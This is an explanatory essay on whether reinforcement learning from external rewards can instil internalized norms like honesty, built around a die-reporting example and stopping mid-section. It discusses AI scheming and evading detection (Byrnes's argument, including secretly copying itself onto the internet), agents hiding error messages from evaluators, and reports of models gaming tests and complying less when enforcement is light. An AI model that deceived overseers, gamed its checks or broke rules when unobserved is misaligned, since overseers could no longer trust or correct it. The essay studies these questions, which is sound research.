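# Can learning from reward produce an inner motivation to follow social norms?

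## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

Social norms are a group's informal rules about what its members must, may or must not do. Many concern visible conduct, such as how loudly to talk, but others concern what goes on in a person's mind. A sincere apology requires regret, a promise in good faith requires an intention to keep it, and an honest statement requires the speaker to believe it. Praise, blame and payment mostly depend on what other people can observe. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore asked whether a learner whose basic rewards depend only on visible acts and their results can come to care about such inner states for their own sake, or only about seeming to have them.

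### The die report

A simple example shows most of the difficulty. A speaker rolls a six-sided die in private and then reports a number. Reports of 1 to 5 earn that many francs, and a report of 6 earns nothing. Occasionally an inspector checks the die and fines the speaker if the die and the report don't match. The honesty norm requires the speaker to report what they believe they rolled, but the payment depends only on the report, and the fine depends on the report and the die, so neither depends on what the speaker believes.

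The case adapts an experiment by the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (*Lies in Disguise*, 2013), who paid students in Zurich on this scale but had no inspector. The experimenters stayed out of the room. Only the first roll counted, but they invited participants to roll several times, officially to test that the die was fair, so that the number left showing on the desk could not incriminate anyone. No one could identify a particular liar. But fair dice and honest reports would produce each number about a sixth of the time, so a surplus of well-paid numbers across the group means that some of its members lied. The case adds an occasional inspection to their design, which brings it closer to ordinary life, where people sometimes get caught.

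The norm concerns what the speaker believes, not whether the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying along with its rivals. On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement they believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta has lied even though his statement is true. Someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not lied.

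Suppose a speaker misreads a die showing 4 as a 3, then reports 4 for the extra franc. The speaker has lied, but the inspector will find nothing wrong. A speaker who misreads a 3 as a 4 and reports 4 has been honest, but will pay the fine. So even an inspector who checked every roll would be enforcing a slightly different rule from the honesty norm.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes it with a few terms. The state is the learner's situation as far as the learner can tell, such as having just seen a 2 with no inspector in sight. The actions are what the learner can do in that state, here the six possible reports. The reward is a single number the learner receives after an action, here the francs earned minus any fine. A policy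 is a rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "report what you saw" or "report 5 unless the inspector is in the room".

The value function is the learner's own estimate of how much reward is still to come. In symbols, the value of a state s is

V(s) = the expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. A state can bring little reward at once and still have a high value because good things usually come after it. Sutton and Barto treat reward as primary and value as secondary, since values are only predictions of reward. Yet they also point out that learners choose by value. This is what makes the question about norms an open one. Evolution or a designer fixes the primary reward, but the estimates that steer behavior are the learner's own, and they can come to attach to things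 that the primary reward does not mention.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman gives a plain account of how this happens. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, describes a learner who expects 1.3 units of reward from an action, receives 2.0, and moves the estimate part of the way, to 1.5. The gap between expectation and result is the prediction error. A further step, temporal difference learning, lets the learner treat the value of what comes next as if it were itself a reward:

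new value of the action = old value + α × (reward + value of what follows − old value)

where α is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time (the discount γ is left out for simplicity).

Suppose a rat must pull a cord to reach a lever, and pressing the lever releases food worth 1. All values start at zero and α is one half. On the first run, pressing the lever leads to food, so the lever's value rises to 0.5. The cord's value stays at zero because the lever was still worth nothing when the rat pulled the cord. On the second run, the cord leads to a lever worth 0.5, so the cord's value rises to 0.25, even though pulling it has never directly produced food. Longer chains work the same way. Cushman traces one in which action D brings reward, C gains value by leading to D, B by leading to C, and A by leading to B.

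A learner who chooses by such stored values is model-free. It has a number for each action but no record of why the number is high. A model-based learner uses a model of what leads to what to predict the likely results of each option, then picks the best. An old experiment on rats distinguishes the two. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it no longer wants to eat, and return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing for food it does not want, as a model-free learner would. Under others it stops, and Cushman concludes that rats, like people, have both kinds of mechanism.

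The same distinction applies to honesty. Cushman contrasts telling George the truth because lying is wrong with telling him the truth because deceiving him would harm him. In the die case, a model-based speaker estimates the chance of an inspection and reports accordingly. A model-free speaker with a long history of fines may have a low stored value for false reports, and so avoid them without thinking about the inspector. In a sense, this speaker already values the act apart from its results. It is much less clear that this amounts to caring about honesty, since the fat rat at the lever values its action in the same way.

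Primary rewards can be external or inner-state. An external reward depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) calls such reward functions "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. He says almost every reward function in the technical literature is of this kind. An inner-state reward depends partly on what the learner is thinking, believing or representing. Byrnes's example is the curiosity reward, which some programmers use to make a learner explore. It rewards novelty, and what is novel depends on what the learner already expects. In the die case, the payment and the fine are external rewards. If the speaker were instead paid for believing the report, as measured by a brain scanner, that payment would be an inner-state reward.

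### Kinds of norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and adds that social pressure and sanctions typically keep them in place. A norm differs from a regular pattern of behavior. The encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) illustrates this with a report that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that no one could expect them to share a kill. They were avoiding a sharing norm that an observer who counted only acts of sharing would have missed.

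Whether someone follows an inner-state norm depends on their beliefs, intentions or motives as well as their visible actions. The honesty norm in the die case is an inner-state norm, but a speed limit is not.

A different distinction concerns why a person follows a rule, whatever the rule is about. The philosopher Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* (2020), imagines a driver who loves speed but keeps to a limit of 55 miles per hour for fear of a ticket. On a stretch of highway that she knows has no police, she speeds up. For her the limit is an incentivized norm, which she follows only as a means to something else. An internalized norm is one that a person is motivated to follow as an end in itself, so her motivation depends much less on rewards, penalties and the chance of disapproval. Kelly distinguishes the two by whether the motivating state responds more directly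 to the incentive or to the rule. Both kinds of motivation are internal, since fear of a ticket is as much inside the driver as respect for the law would be.

People can also know a rule without any motive to follow it, as a scholar knows the customs of ancient Sparta. They can impose rules on themselves too, such as writing in a journal every day, though Kelly suspects this relies on rather different psychological mechanisms.

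"Inner-state" describes what a norm is about, while "internalized" describes why someone follows it. A driver who keeps to 55 on an empty road because it is the limit has internalized a norm about visible conduct. A speaker who reports a die roll honestly only when an inspection seems likely is following an inner-state norm because of incentives, or at least producing the reports that norm would require. The hard case is a learner that has internalized an inner-state norm after receiving only external rewards.

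### Three questions

Discussions of the subject often run together three questions, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

1. Reliability: can external rewards produce dependable compliance with a norm?
2. Secrecy: can they produce compliance that survives the learner's certainty of not being caught?
3. Caring: can they lead the learner to care about the inner state itself?

Reliability is the easiest to test, since it takes only a count of true reports under the usual inspections. Simple arithmetic suggests that external rewards can do a lot to produce it. Suppose an inspector who finds a false report takes back the payment and charges ten francs. A speaker who has rolled a 2 earns two francs by saying so. Reporting a 5 instead earns five francs if no one looks and loses ten if someone does. If the chance of inspection is p, the lie earns 5(1 − p) − 10p, or 5 − 15p, francs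 on average, so it pays better than the truth only if p is below one fifth. The temptation to lie is greatest after rolling a 6, which earns nothing, and the threshold there is one third. Inspecting more than a third of the rolls therefore makes accurate reporting the best-paid policy for every roll, whatever the speaker thinks of honesty.

To test the role of secrecy, we need to see what the speaker does when the inspections stop and the speaker knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes instrumental from intrinsic motivation in much the same way. On the instrumental view, people stop complying when the reward, punishment or social expectation is removed. The speaker must be certain that nobody is checking, which is harder to arrange than it looks. In the basic version of the Zurich experiment, nobody could prove a lie, but the experimenter could still see who had reported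 a 5 and think a little less of them. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi therefore ran a version in which participants took their coins from an envelope, sealed up the rest and dropped it in a box by the door, so that no one could tell even who had reported what. They ran another version with no die, in which participants chose a payment from zero to five francs. Honesty can't explain why anyone takes less than five in that version, because there is no die roll to report. One likely motive is reluctance to look greedy, which could be mistaken for honesty when there is a die.

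Even compliance in secret doesn't prove that a person cares about the norm. A model-free speaker may keep reporting truthfully out of habit for a while after the last inspection. If the speaker occasionally tries a false report and finds that it brings more reward, the stored values will shift and the habit should fade, so a long run without inspections is more informative than a single round. But even a long run can mislead, because a speaker who never tries lying will never discover that it has become safe. A lie in secret doesn't prove that a person doesn't care, either, because a stronger motive can outweigh an intrinsic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a diner who feels motivated to follow the rule of leaving a 20 percent tip but keeps the money anyway.

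Evidence that a speaker cares about honesty has to come from situations in which the speaker's belief conflicts with everything others can observe. Suppose the inspector relies on a camera, and the speaker knows that it will record a 4 where the speaker saw a 3. Reporting 4 would now bring the higher payment and agree with the record, but the honest report is still 3. A speaker who reports 3 and accepts the fine is following belief rather than the check. Regretting a lie that happened to be true, or objecting to such a lie from somebody else, would also be some evidence of caring. None of these is decisive, since a speaker with a fixed habit of reporting what they believe would also pass the camera test. With people, researchers can also consider the reasons speakers give, though rewards can shape those statements as they shape other visible behavior. With an artificial learner, researchers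 may be able to look inside and check whether anything in its value estimates responds to the match between belief and report.

### Who asks

Researchers studying how children become moral have long asked this question. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that long interaction with parents and other important people turns shared rules into personal needs, after which guilt and shame keep people compliant without outside sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an early theory of norms and reports a good deal of evidence against it as a general account. Psychologists have since reframed the question in terms of reward and value. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) fits the main competing explanations of why people comply into the framework of reinforcement learning to find which variables a norm might change.

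The philosopher Colombo (2013) proposes in *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* that the brain could produce compliance with social norms by combining reinforcement learning with Bayesian inference, which uses probability to update beliefs. Kelly asks whether the motive to follow a norm is basic or derived from emotions and other drives.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, approach the question as engineers. They choose the primary reward, which in practice is nearly always external. Byrnes describes the usual arrangement for a chatbot, in which the language model produces a text and a second model, trained on examples of good and bad behavior, assigns it a number based on the text alone. He worries that a penalty for lying is then indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, and that the learner will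 end up motivated only to avoid getting caught.

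## The argument that external rewards teach an agent not to get caught

In July 2025 Byrnes expanded his worry about penalties for lying into a general argument. He concludes that a sufficiently capable learner whose rewards are all external will come to want to break rules whenever it can do so safely. The steps are these:

1. An external reward can respond only to violations that somebody or something detects, so a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught.
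2. Detection is imperfect. The learner finds out what the rules are partly by breaking them, and no overseer catches every violation, especially the borderline ones.
3. Some undetected violations earn more than obedience would have. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently, but it reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time.
4. Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the learner's values to predict reward better, so over time the motivation settles on the rule with the exception.

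In a February 2025 dialogue with himself, which the July essay condenses, Byrnes allows that the learner might simply dislike cheating that other people can see, without thinking about getting caught at all. It would experience visible and invisible cheating as different kinds of act, as a person experiences tofu and feta as different foods, so punishment for one would not put it off the other.

The dialogue also applies the argument to belief. Suppose a learner earns reward for saying things it believes. Sooner or later it will say something it is only 95 percent sure of and get the same reward. Then it will try 90 percent, and so on. Byrnes expects the learner to end up valuing the statements regardless of whether it believes them.

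Byrnes also sees a smooth path from small undetected violations to large ones, since flattery shades into manipulation, and leaving out a detail shades into covering one's tracks. The extreme case, which he calls "scheming", is an AI system that would like to copy itself secretly onto the internet and gather money and power there, because a powerful ally outside the laboratory would help with almost any goal. He admits that the basic argument for scheming isn't conclusive, because training can fail to find a strategy that would have earned a high reward.

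Byrnes's argument is about a future kind of AI that learns by powerful model-based reinforcement learning, as he thinks the brain does. He extends it to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning and not from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025 he did not think this was true of any existing language model. The argument concerns what the learner would want to do, even if it never gets a chance to do it without getting caught. Byrnes exempts humans because he thinks their innate social drives respond to thoughts as well as deeds.

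### The die report in numbers

The die case shows how much depends on how well the learner can tell when a check is coming. In a simplified version, every false report gains the speaker 1 franc over the truth. An inspector checks 30 percent of reports and fines a caught liar 5 francs, so a caught lie leaves the speaker 4 francs worse off than an honest report.

A speaker who always lies averages 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 francs per roll, so honesty is better than always lying. But suppose a light in the corridor shows whether the inspector is on duty. A speaker who lies only when the light is off does so on 70 percent of rolls, never pays a fine, and averages 0.7 francs. The inspector's records for this speaker would look just like an honest person's.

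Real cues are less reliable. If the light is right with probability q, whether or not a check is coming, then lying only when it signals safety earns on average

0.7q − 0.3 × 4 × (1 − q) = 1.9q − 1.2

francs per roll. The first term comes from lies that nobody checks, the second from lies told on a false signal.

| Accuracy of the cue | Average gain over honesty, in francs per roll |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | −0.25 |
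| 60% | −0.06 |
| 70% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

Selective lying earns more than honesty only if the cue is right more than about 63 percent of the time. Heavier fines raise that threshold, to about 95 percent for a fine of 50 francs. A speaker with a perfect cue is never fined, so the size of the fine makes no difference to them. More frequent checks reduce that speaker's income, but even if the inspector checks 99 percent of reports, selective lying still earns a hundredth of a franc more per roll than honesty.

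The same fines also teach different learners different values. Suppose the speaker judges a false report by adding two learned numbers, one for its falsehood and one for any sign of a check. If the sign is perfectly reliable, prediction errors push the first number toward +1 and the second toward −5, so the speaker learns to like false reports and dislike inspections. A speaker who can see no sign of a check has only the first number to adjust. It settles at −0.5, which is something closer to a dislike of lying.

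All this assumes that the speaker keeps trying lies under both conditions. A beginner who can't yet read the light will find that lying loses money on average, and may stop lying before discovering that some lies are safe.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

A theorem about AI training makes part of this argument precise. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behavior, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the model learns to maximize it. Lang and colleagues assumed that the model sees everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only some of it and forms a belief about the rest. Earlier analyses assumed that evaluators see everything.

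Write J(π) for the true average reward of a policy π, and J_obs(π) for the average reward that the evaluator would estimate from what they can see. Sometimes the evaluator overestimates what happened and sometimes they underestimate it. If E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the average sizes of these two errors, then

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

With unlimited comparisons, standard training finds a policy that maximizes J_obs, the one that looks best. The theorem assumes deterministic observations, so a given state always looks the same, although different states may look alike. It compares a policy that only looks best with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that it looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. Overjustification means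 that it sacrifices true reward to keep the evaluator from underestimating it.

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other policy, so J_obs − J is larger for the best-looking policy. By the equation above, this requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

In the main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and an evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. When a package doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator suspects that the agent either never tried to install it or hid a failure. If the evaluator considers a hidden failure unlikely enough, training favors hiding errors. In simulations, the switch to hiding errors came exactly where Lang and colleagues had calculated. Their example of overjustification is an agent that fills the log with unwanted detail because the evaluator would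 otherwise doubt that it had done the work. In the die case, an honest speaker who paid to film every roll would be doing something similar.

The theorem supports the early steps of Byrnes's argument better than the last one. It concerns which policy scores best after unlimited feedback, so it doesn't guarantee that a real training run will produce that policy. It doesn't apply where the best policy also looks best. The difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is disappears if the evaluator knows exactly what policy the agent is following and reasons perfectly about its effects, though Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Their definition of deceptive inflation also doesn't mention what the agent wants, so an agent could hide errors from habit and still satisfy it.

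Lang and colleagues show that allowing for what the evaluator can't see helps, up to a point. Even with a perfect account of the evaluator's beliefs, several incompatible reward functions can fit the feedback. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of how good the two outcomes are. A learner could give either outcome an arbitrarily high value and still match every choice. Lang and colleagues also prove that where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the reward. In a test on four simple cases, the corrected method found the best policy in three where the standard method had failed, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

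### Objections and replies

Byrnes doubts that punishing a learner for sneaky behavior would make it dislike sneaky behavior, even if overseers used honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave in apparent secrecy. He thinks a learner caught in a honeypot would conclude that this opportunity had been a bad one, and would get better at recognizing good ones. He compares this to buying a lousy scone, which doesn't stop anyone from liking good scones. He also gives the example of a prisoner whom the guards catch and punish after several escape attempts. If a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open, nobody would expect the prisoner to stay in his cell.

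The prison example is weaker than it looks, because the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, while a learner in training may have no earlier desire to lie. In that case, as the die case shows, whether punishment teaches the learner to avoid lying itself depends on how well it can recognize a safe lie when it makes its choice. Byrnes expects very powerful systems to be good at this, and honeypots may not be able to keep up. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) point out in *Norms at a Price* that trainers have to score a staged episode to learn from it. Honeypots therefore make the learner expect a score in more situations, but it can still behave differently wherever it can tell that nobody is scoring.

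Another objection is that learning algorithms often favor simple solutions, and "follow the rules" is a simpler policy than "follow the rules except when nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that these algorithms also learn exceptions easily when the exceptions help to predict reward. For example, the game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue. He says a preference for simplicity might decide between two otherwise equal policies, but these are not equal because the learner has found out for itself that undetected violations are rewarded.

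This reply works for lies that go unnoticed but still earn the learner a franc. It doesn't cover situations that never affect training, where the learner gets no evidence either way. Baum and colleagues leave open what happens in those situations. A preference for simplicity would favor a learner that always complies, but language models can already tell contexts apart, and a tendency to reuse existing abilities would favor one that complies only in some contexts.

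The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested using a reward function that gets smarter along with the learner. Byrnes at first took this to mean that AI assistants would help to catch bad behavior, and objected that the assistants would be imperfect and might themselves be scheming. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the assistants only need to be good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit them. He thought Byrnes was assuming that the hostile system had perfect abilities while the helpful ones had flaws. Shah also wrote that the process could start with a human overseer who isn't scheming, and each trustworthy assistant could then help to oversee the next.

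Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to what he had written and revised the passage twice. He now concedes that good assistants might keep a learner from progressing far from small violations toward large ones, and he gives that progression less weight in his argument. He still holds that any remaining gaps in detection would teach the learner to want to avoid getting caught. He and Shah are partly answering different questions, since Shah's standard is whether oversight can prevent exploitation, while Byrnes asks what the learner would do if it were certain that oversight had failed.

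Shah also raised an objection about the period over which a learner is rewarded. One proposal, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each short step according to an overseer's judgment of its long-term merits, so the learner gains nothing from a plan's later results. Byrnes rejects it mainly because he thinks it would make systems less capable. Shah replied that even ordinary training rewards only what happens within some limited period, and a learner should want to seek power secretly only if doing so increases its reward within that period. Byrnes had mentioned a secondary worry that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term desires. Shah said this worry supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". Byrnes agreed and moved the point to a footnote.

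He didn't change his mind on the main issue. He argued that a model-based learner can imagine distant consequences and find them attractive, regardless of the length of its training episodes, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. The objection about time applies mostly to more ambitious forms of scheming anyway. A false die report is rewarded immediately, so short episodes don't discourage it.

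The remaining objection is that developers already train language models with human feedback, and those models don't plot to escape. Byrnes thinks today's human-feedback training is too weak to be a fair test. It makes small adjustments to a model that got most of its abilities from pretraining, and developers limit the changes because stronger optimization produces nonsense, such as endless repetition of the word "bean". He was already less confident about training that rewards answers a computer can check, since models trained that way had often lied and cheated.

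Evidence of minor rule-breaking has since grown. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or playing down problems in their work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games, one of which tested whether they complied only in certain contexts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning.

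Models also differ a great deal. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models. Some models treated rules as binding regardless of enforcement. Others seemed to weigh the risk. In one condition, half the models complied less when told that enforcement was light than when told nothing about it, and the compliance of one model, Kimi, fell from 93 to 40 percent. These results show that some current models' compliance depends on enforcement, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused this, and the steadier models are evidence that it isn't universal.

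### Reward as a shaper of habits

*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), by the AI researcher Alex Turner, took a different view of what reward does three years before Byrnes's essay. It argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, and that trained agents don't generally want reward itself. For example, someone who eats pizza with friends becomes more likely to have thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "this will be fun". If they weren't thinking about their brain's reward system at the time, the experience won't make them care about that system.

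Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. While it works, the robot is representing trash and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and put it away. Later it may learn what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but its training has not reinforced a wish to do so. It might avoid pressing the button because it foresees that doing so would make it care about buttons and neglect trash, as many people avoid addictive drugs because of how the drugs would change them.

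Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms reach the reward-maximizing policy if the learner explores every option thoroughly, but a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that value reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it produced people who care about many other things. And if reward always comes with some other feature, such as trash in the bin, training selects for that feature just as strongly.

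On this view, the order of learning matters. A speaker in the die case might begin with a habit of looking at the die and saying what it shows. Honest reports earn money on most rolls, which strengthens the habit. By the time the speaker understands the light in the corridor, the habit may be so strong that they never try a safe lie. They might even avoid trying one because they don't want to become someone who lies for a franc.

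Turner disputes the idea that agents will value the reward signal itself. Byrnes's argument doesn't require that idea, so how far the two conflict depends on what the learner is supposed to want. A speaker who lies whenever the light is off, for example, may care only about francs. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay about when training favors reasoning about reward, illustrates the difference with a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of its own reward signal, or it might force the user to exercise on pain of death. Both outcomes are bad, but only in the first does the assistant value reward itself. Turner later stressed that finding unintended ways to score well is different from wanting the score, and that his essay had been about wanting the score.

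Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that agents would form other values before they knew about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present early enough for training to strengthen them. He now considers reward-loving systems more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

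Turner's case does threaten Byrnes's conclusion where it claims that a learner can keep its early values by avoiding experiences that would change them. Byrnes himself defended a version of this claim when readers discussed the 2022 essay. One commenter objected that it works only if doing the intended task almost always earns the most reward. If a learner can nearly always do slightly better by considering what will please its evaluator, the commenter reasoned, it can't avoid the temptation the way people avoid cocaine. Byrnes replied that other features of a learning algorithm might still favor the less rewarding policy, but by 2025 he had moved closer to the commenter's view. He now argues that small acts of flattery and omission are so close to acceptable behavior that a learner will drift into them before it is wise enough to protect its values.

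### What must happen and what could happen

Whether an early habit lasts depends partly on whether the alternative earns more or merely earns the same. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explore this with a learner that chooses among three actions. At each step, training changes its preference for an action in proportion to

(how often the learner already chooses it) × (its reward − the average reward).

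When two actions share the highest reward, the second factor is the same for both, so the more common one gains faster. Its lead grows until it dominates, so the agent keeps its early habit and the reward doesn't correct it.

When one action earns more reward than another, an early habit of choosing the less rewarded action can last only for a time. Geodesic consider a model that can honestly complete 80 percent of its tasks but has a way of cheating that always works. If cheating is rare at the start, the model first learns to do the tasks honestly. With enough further training it shifts toward cheating, and in the idealized version of the simulation it always ends up there. When the simulation uses small random samples, as real training does, luck in the first few steps can lead similar learners to behave differently.

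The same rule gives a rough idea of how long honesty could last in the die case. Suppose a speaker can report honestly or lie selectively, and lying selectively earns 0.7 francs more. If p is the chance of selective lying, its log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) grow at a rate proportional to 0.7 × p × (1 − p), which is very slow when p is small. A speaker who starts by lying selectively in one roll in a thousand will take about ten times as long to become a habitual liar as one who starts at one in a hundred, and a speaker who never tries it will never become one.

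Developers have begun to use formulas of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviors will spread during reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand and how much reward they earn. It found that combining the two factors improved its predictions, which it compared with results from 318 training runs. But early frequency may matter less if learning goes through abrupt changes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that later policies can work in a fundamentally different way from the earlier ones they replace, so further training might replace a good start rather than refine it. Varied training could also weaken habits that belong to particular tasks. In the model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how the grader works becomes more common relative to these habits as the number of different tasks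 grows, provided that this reasoning is useful and carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do. The essay describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic.

So step 4 of Byrnes's argument holds in the long run if safe violations keep earning more reward, the learner can recognize them, and it continues to try them. If any of these conditions fails, an honest policy could survive. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the dependence on reward by comparing two email assistants. One never discloses private messages, and the other discloses them only when nobody will notice. When a reviewer would notice a disclosure, both behave well and earn the same reward. When the reviewer would miss it and the episode counts toward training, the second assistant can close a deal by leaking a message, so it earns more. In episodes that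 aren't used for training, the two behave differently, but this doesn't affect what they learn.

Byrnes's argument is strongest for violations that go undetected during training, because those are the only cases where the reward actively favors selective compliance. The reward does not determine how the agent behaves outside training, and Baum and colleagues explicitly do not claim that trained models must comply only conditionally. A recent experiment suggests that a model's initial goals and attitudes can determine the outcome. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that training only on monitored episodes made a model more prone to comply only when watched if it had first been given certain goals and attitudes. The same training did not have this effect in most runs with a control model that lacked them.

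*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* also argues that, even with perfect detection, a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains, and a large enough gain outweighs any penalty. A speaker who avoids lying solely because of a 5-franc fine will lie for 6 francs in front of the inspector. Someone who has internalized the norm would not count the 6 francs as a reason to lie. Turner's account suggests a way around this, because a strengthened habit needn't involve weighing penalties against gains. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a firm constraint might emerge inside a trained network, but they see nothing in the reward that would select for it.

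The question of motive is even more open. Selective lying earns more than honesty, but an accurate report earns the same whether the speaker cares about the truth or only about the fine. Geodesic simulate this situation with a learner that starts with a mixture of motives, two of which produce identical behavior in training and different behavior elsewhere. Whichever of the two is more common at the start comes to dominate. Three runs with different starting mixtures looked identical throughout training, but only the one that began with more of the good motive behaved well in a new situation.

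## Where a norm can be represented in a reward-based learner

A norm can change different parts of learners' decision-making and still produce the same behavior in training. One learner doesn't lie because it expects a fine, another because it finds lying unpleasant, and a third because it never thinks of lying. Morris and Cushman sort theories of norm compliance by which part of a reinforcement learner the norm would have to change.

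### Five places for a norm

To make a choice, a learner has to recognize the situation, think of options and evaluate them. It can evaluate an option by predicting its results and how rewarding they would be, or by looking up a stored value. A norm could affect any of these steps, and the honesty norm from the die case would take a different form in each.

| Part of the learner | The honesty norm in that part |
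|---|---|
| Model of consequences | A prediction that reporting a number I didn't see may lead to a fine |
| Stored value of an action | A low number attached to reporting anything except what I saw |
| Reward | A cost that comes with the false report itself, whatever happens next |
| Set of options considered | Only the number I saw comes to mind as something to report |
| Division of situations | Occasions differ by what I saw, not by whether anyone is watching |

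If the norm is in the model of consequences, people comply because of what they expect to happen if they don't. Compliance should then stop as soon as a speaker believes that inspections have stopped, without the speaker having to try a lie first. A speaker who doubts the announcement may stay honest much longer. The expected consequence can also be harm to another person rather than a fine. Someone who tells the truth to avoid that harm will continue after the last inspection, but has no reason to avoid a harmless lie.

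If the norm is represented in the stored value of an action, compliance is a habit, an idea that Cushman applied to moral judgment. The habit outlasts the fines, but perhaps not for long once the speaker tries lying. Suppose the fines have left lying with a stored value of −0.5 francs relative to honesty. Each lie now brings 1 franc, and the speaker moves the stored value a tenth of the way toward that reward each time. The value rises to −0.35, then −0.22, then −0.09, and passes zero after the fourth lie, which ends the habit.

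Theories of internalization place the norm in the reward itself, so a learner who lies receives an internal penalty in addition to any fine. This penalty remains when the fines end. Experience doesn't weaken it, because every new lie brings it again. The penalty is finite, however, so a large enough payment should outweigh it.

The remaining theory is that people comply because violations don't occur to them. A speaker who never considers a false report will be honest whatever the size of the payment, and even after inspections end. But a casual remark that nobody would find out about a false report could end this kind of honesty at once. Such honesty is also hard to observe in the laboratory, because listing the possible reports and their payoffs brings the false ones to mind.

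Norms could also act on how a learner divides up situations, a possibility that Morris and Cushman leave open without tying it to an established theory. A speaker who treats all lies as one kind of act stores a single value for them, reflecting their average result. Suppose a quarter of this speaker's lies happen in the laboratory, where they now safely earn 1 franc, and the rest still cost half a franc on average. The overall average is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so the speaker should stay honest even in the laboratory. This prediction changes if the speaker starts to see the laboratory as a special case.

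Few experiments separate these theories cleanly. Researchers have often hurried people through cooperation games, on the assumption that haste favors habit over planning, and many found more cooperation. Morris and Cushman wrote in 2018 that a proper test would also vary whether a norm applies, to see whether haste matters only when the norm applies, and that such studies had often not been done. One experiment tried to teach some participants a norm of competition and found that haste still made them more cooperative. But the teaching had barely worked, since the competitive and cooperative groups' average contributions differed by about one cent out of forty.

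The die speaker's primary rewards are all external, so the reward initially contains no penalty for lying itself. The norm can enter the reward only if something learned comes to act as a reward, as would happen if people acquired an inner predictor of a caregiver's approval. Any learner can represent the norm in the other four places. Formal models can be built without choosing among these places in advance. For example, norm-augmented Markov games, a framework for simulated agents that infer a community's norms, allow an agent to comply either for strategic reasons or for the norm's own sake.

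### A cost on the mismatch between belief and report

The simplified die case from the previous section shows what difference an inner-state reward would make. A false report gains 1 franc over the truth, and a caught liar pays 5. Let p be the chance of a check, as the speaker judges it when choosing. Now add a cost of c francs whenever the report differs from what the speaker believes:

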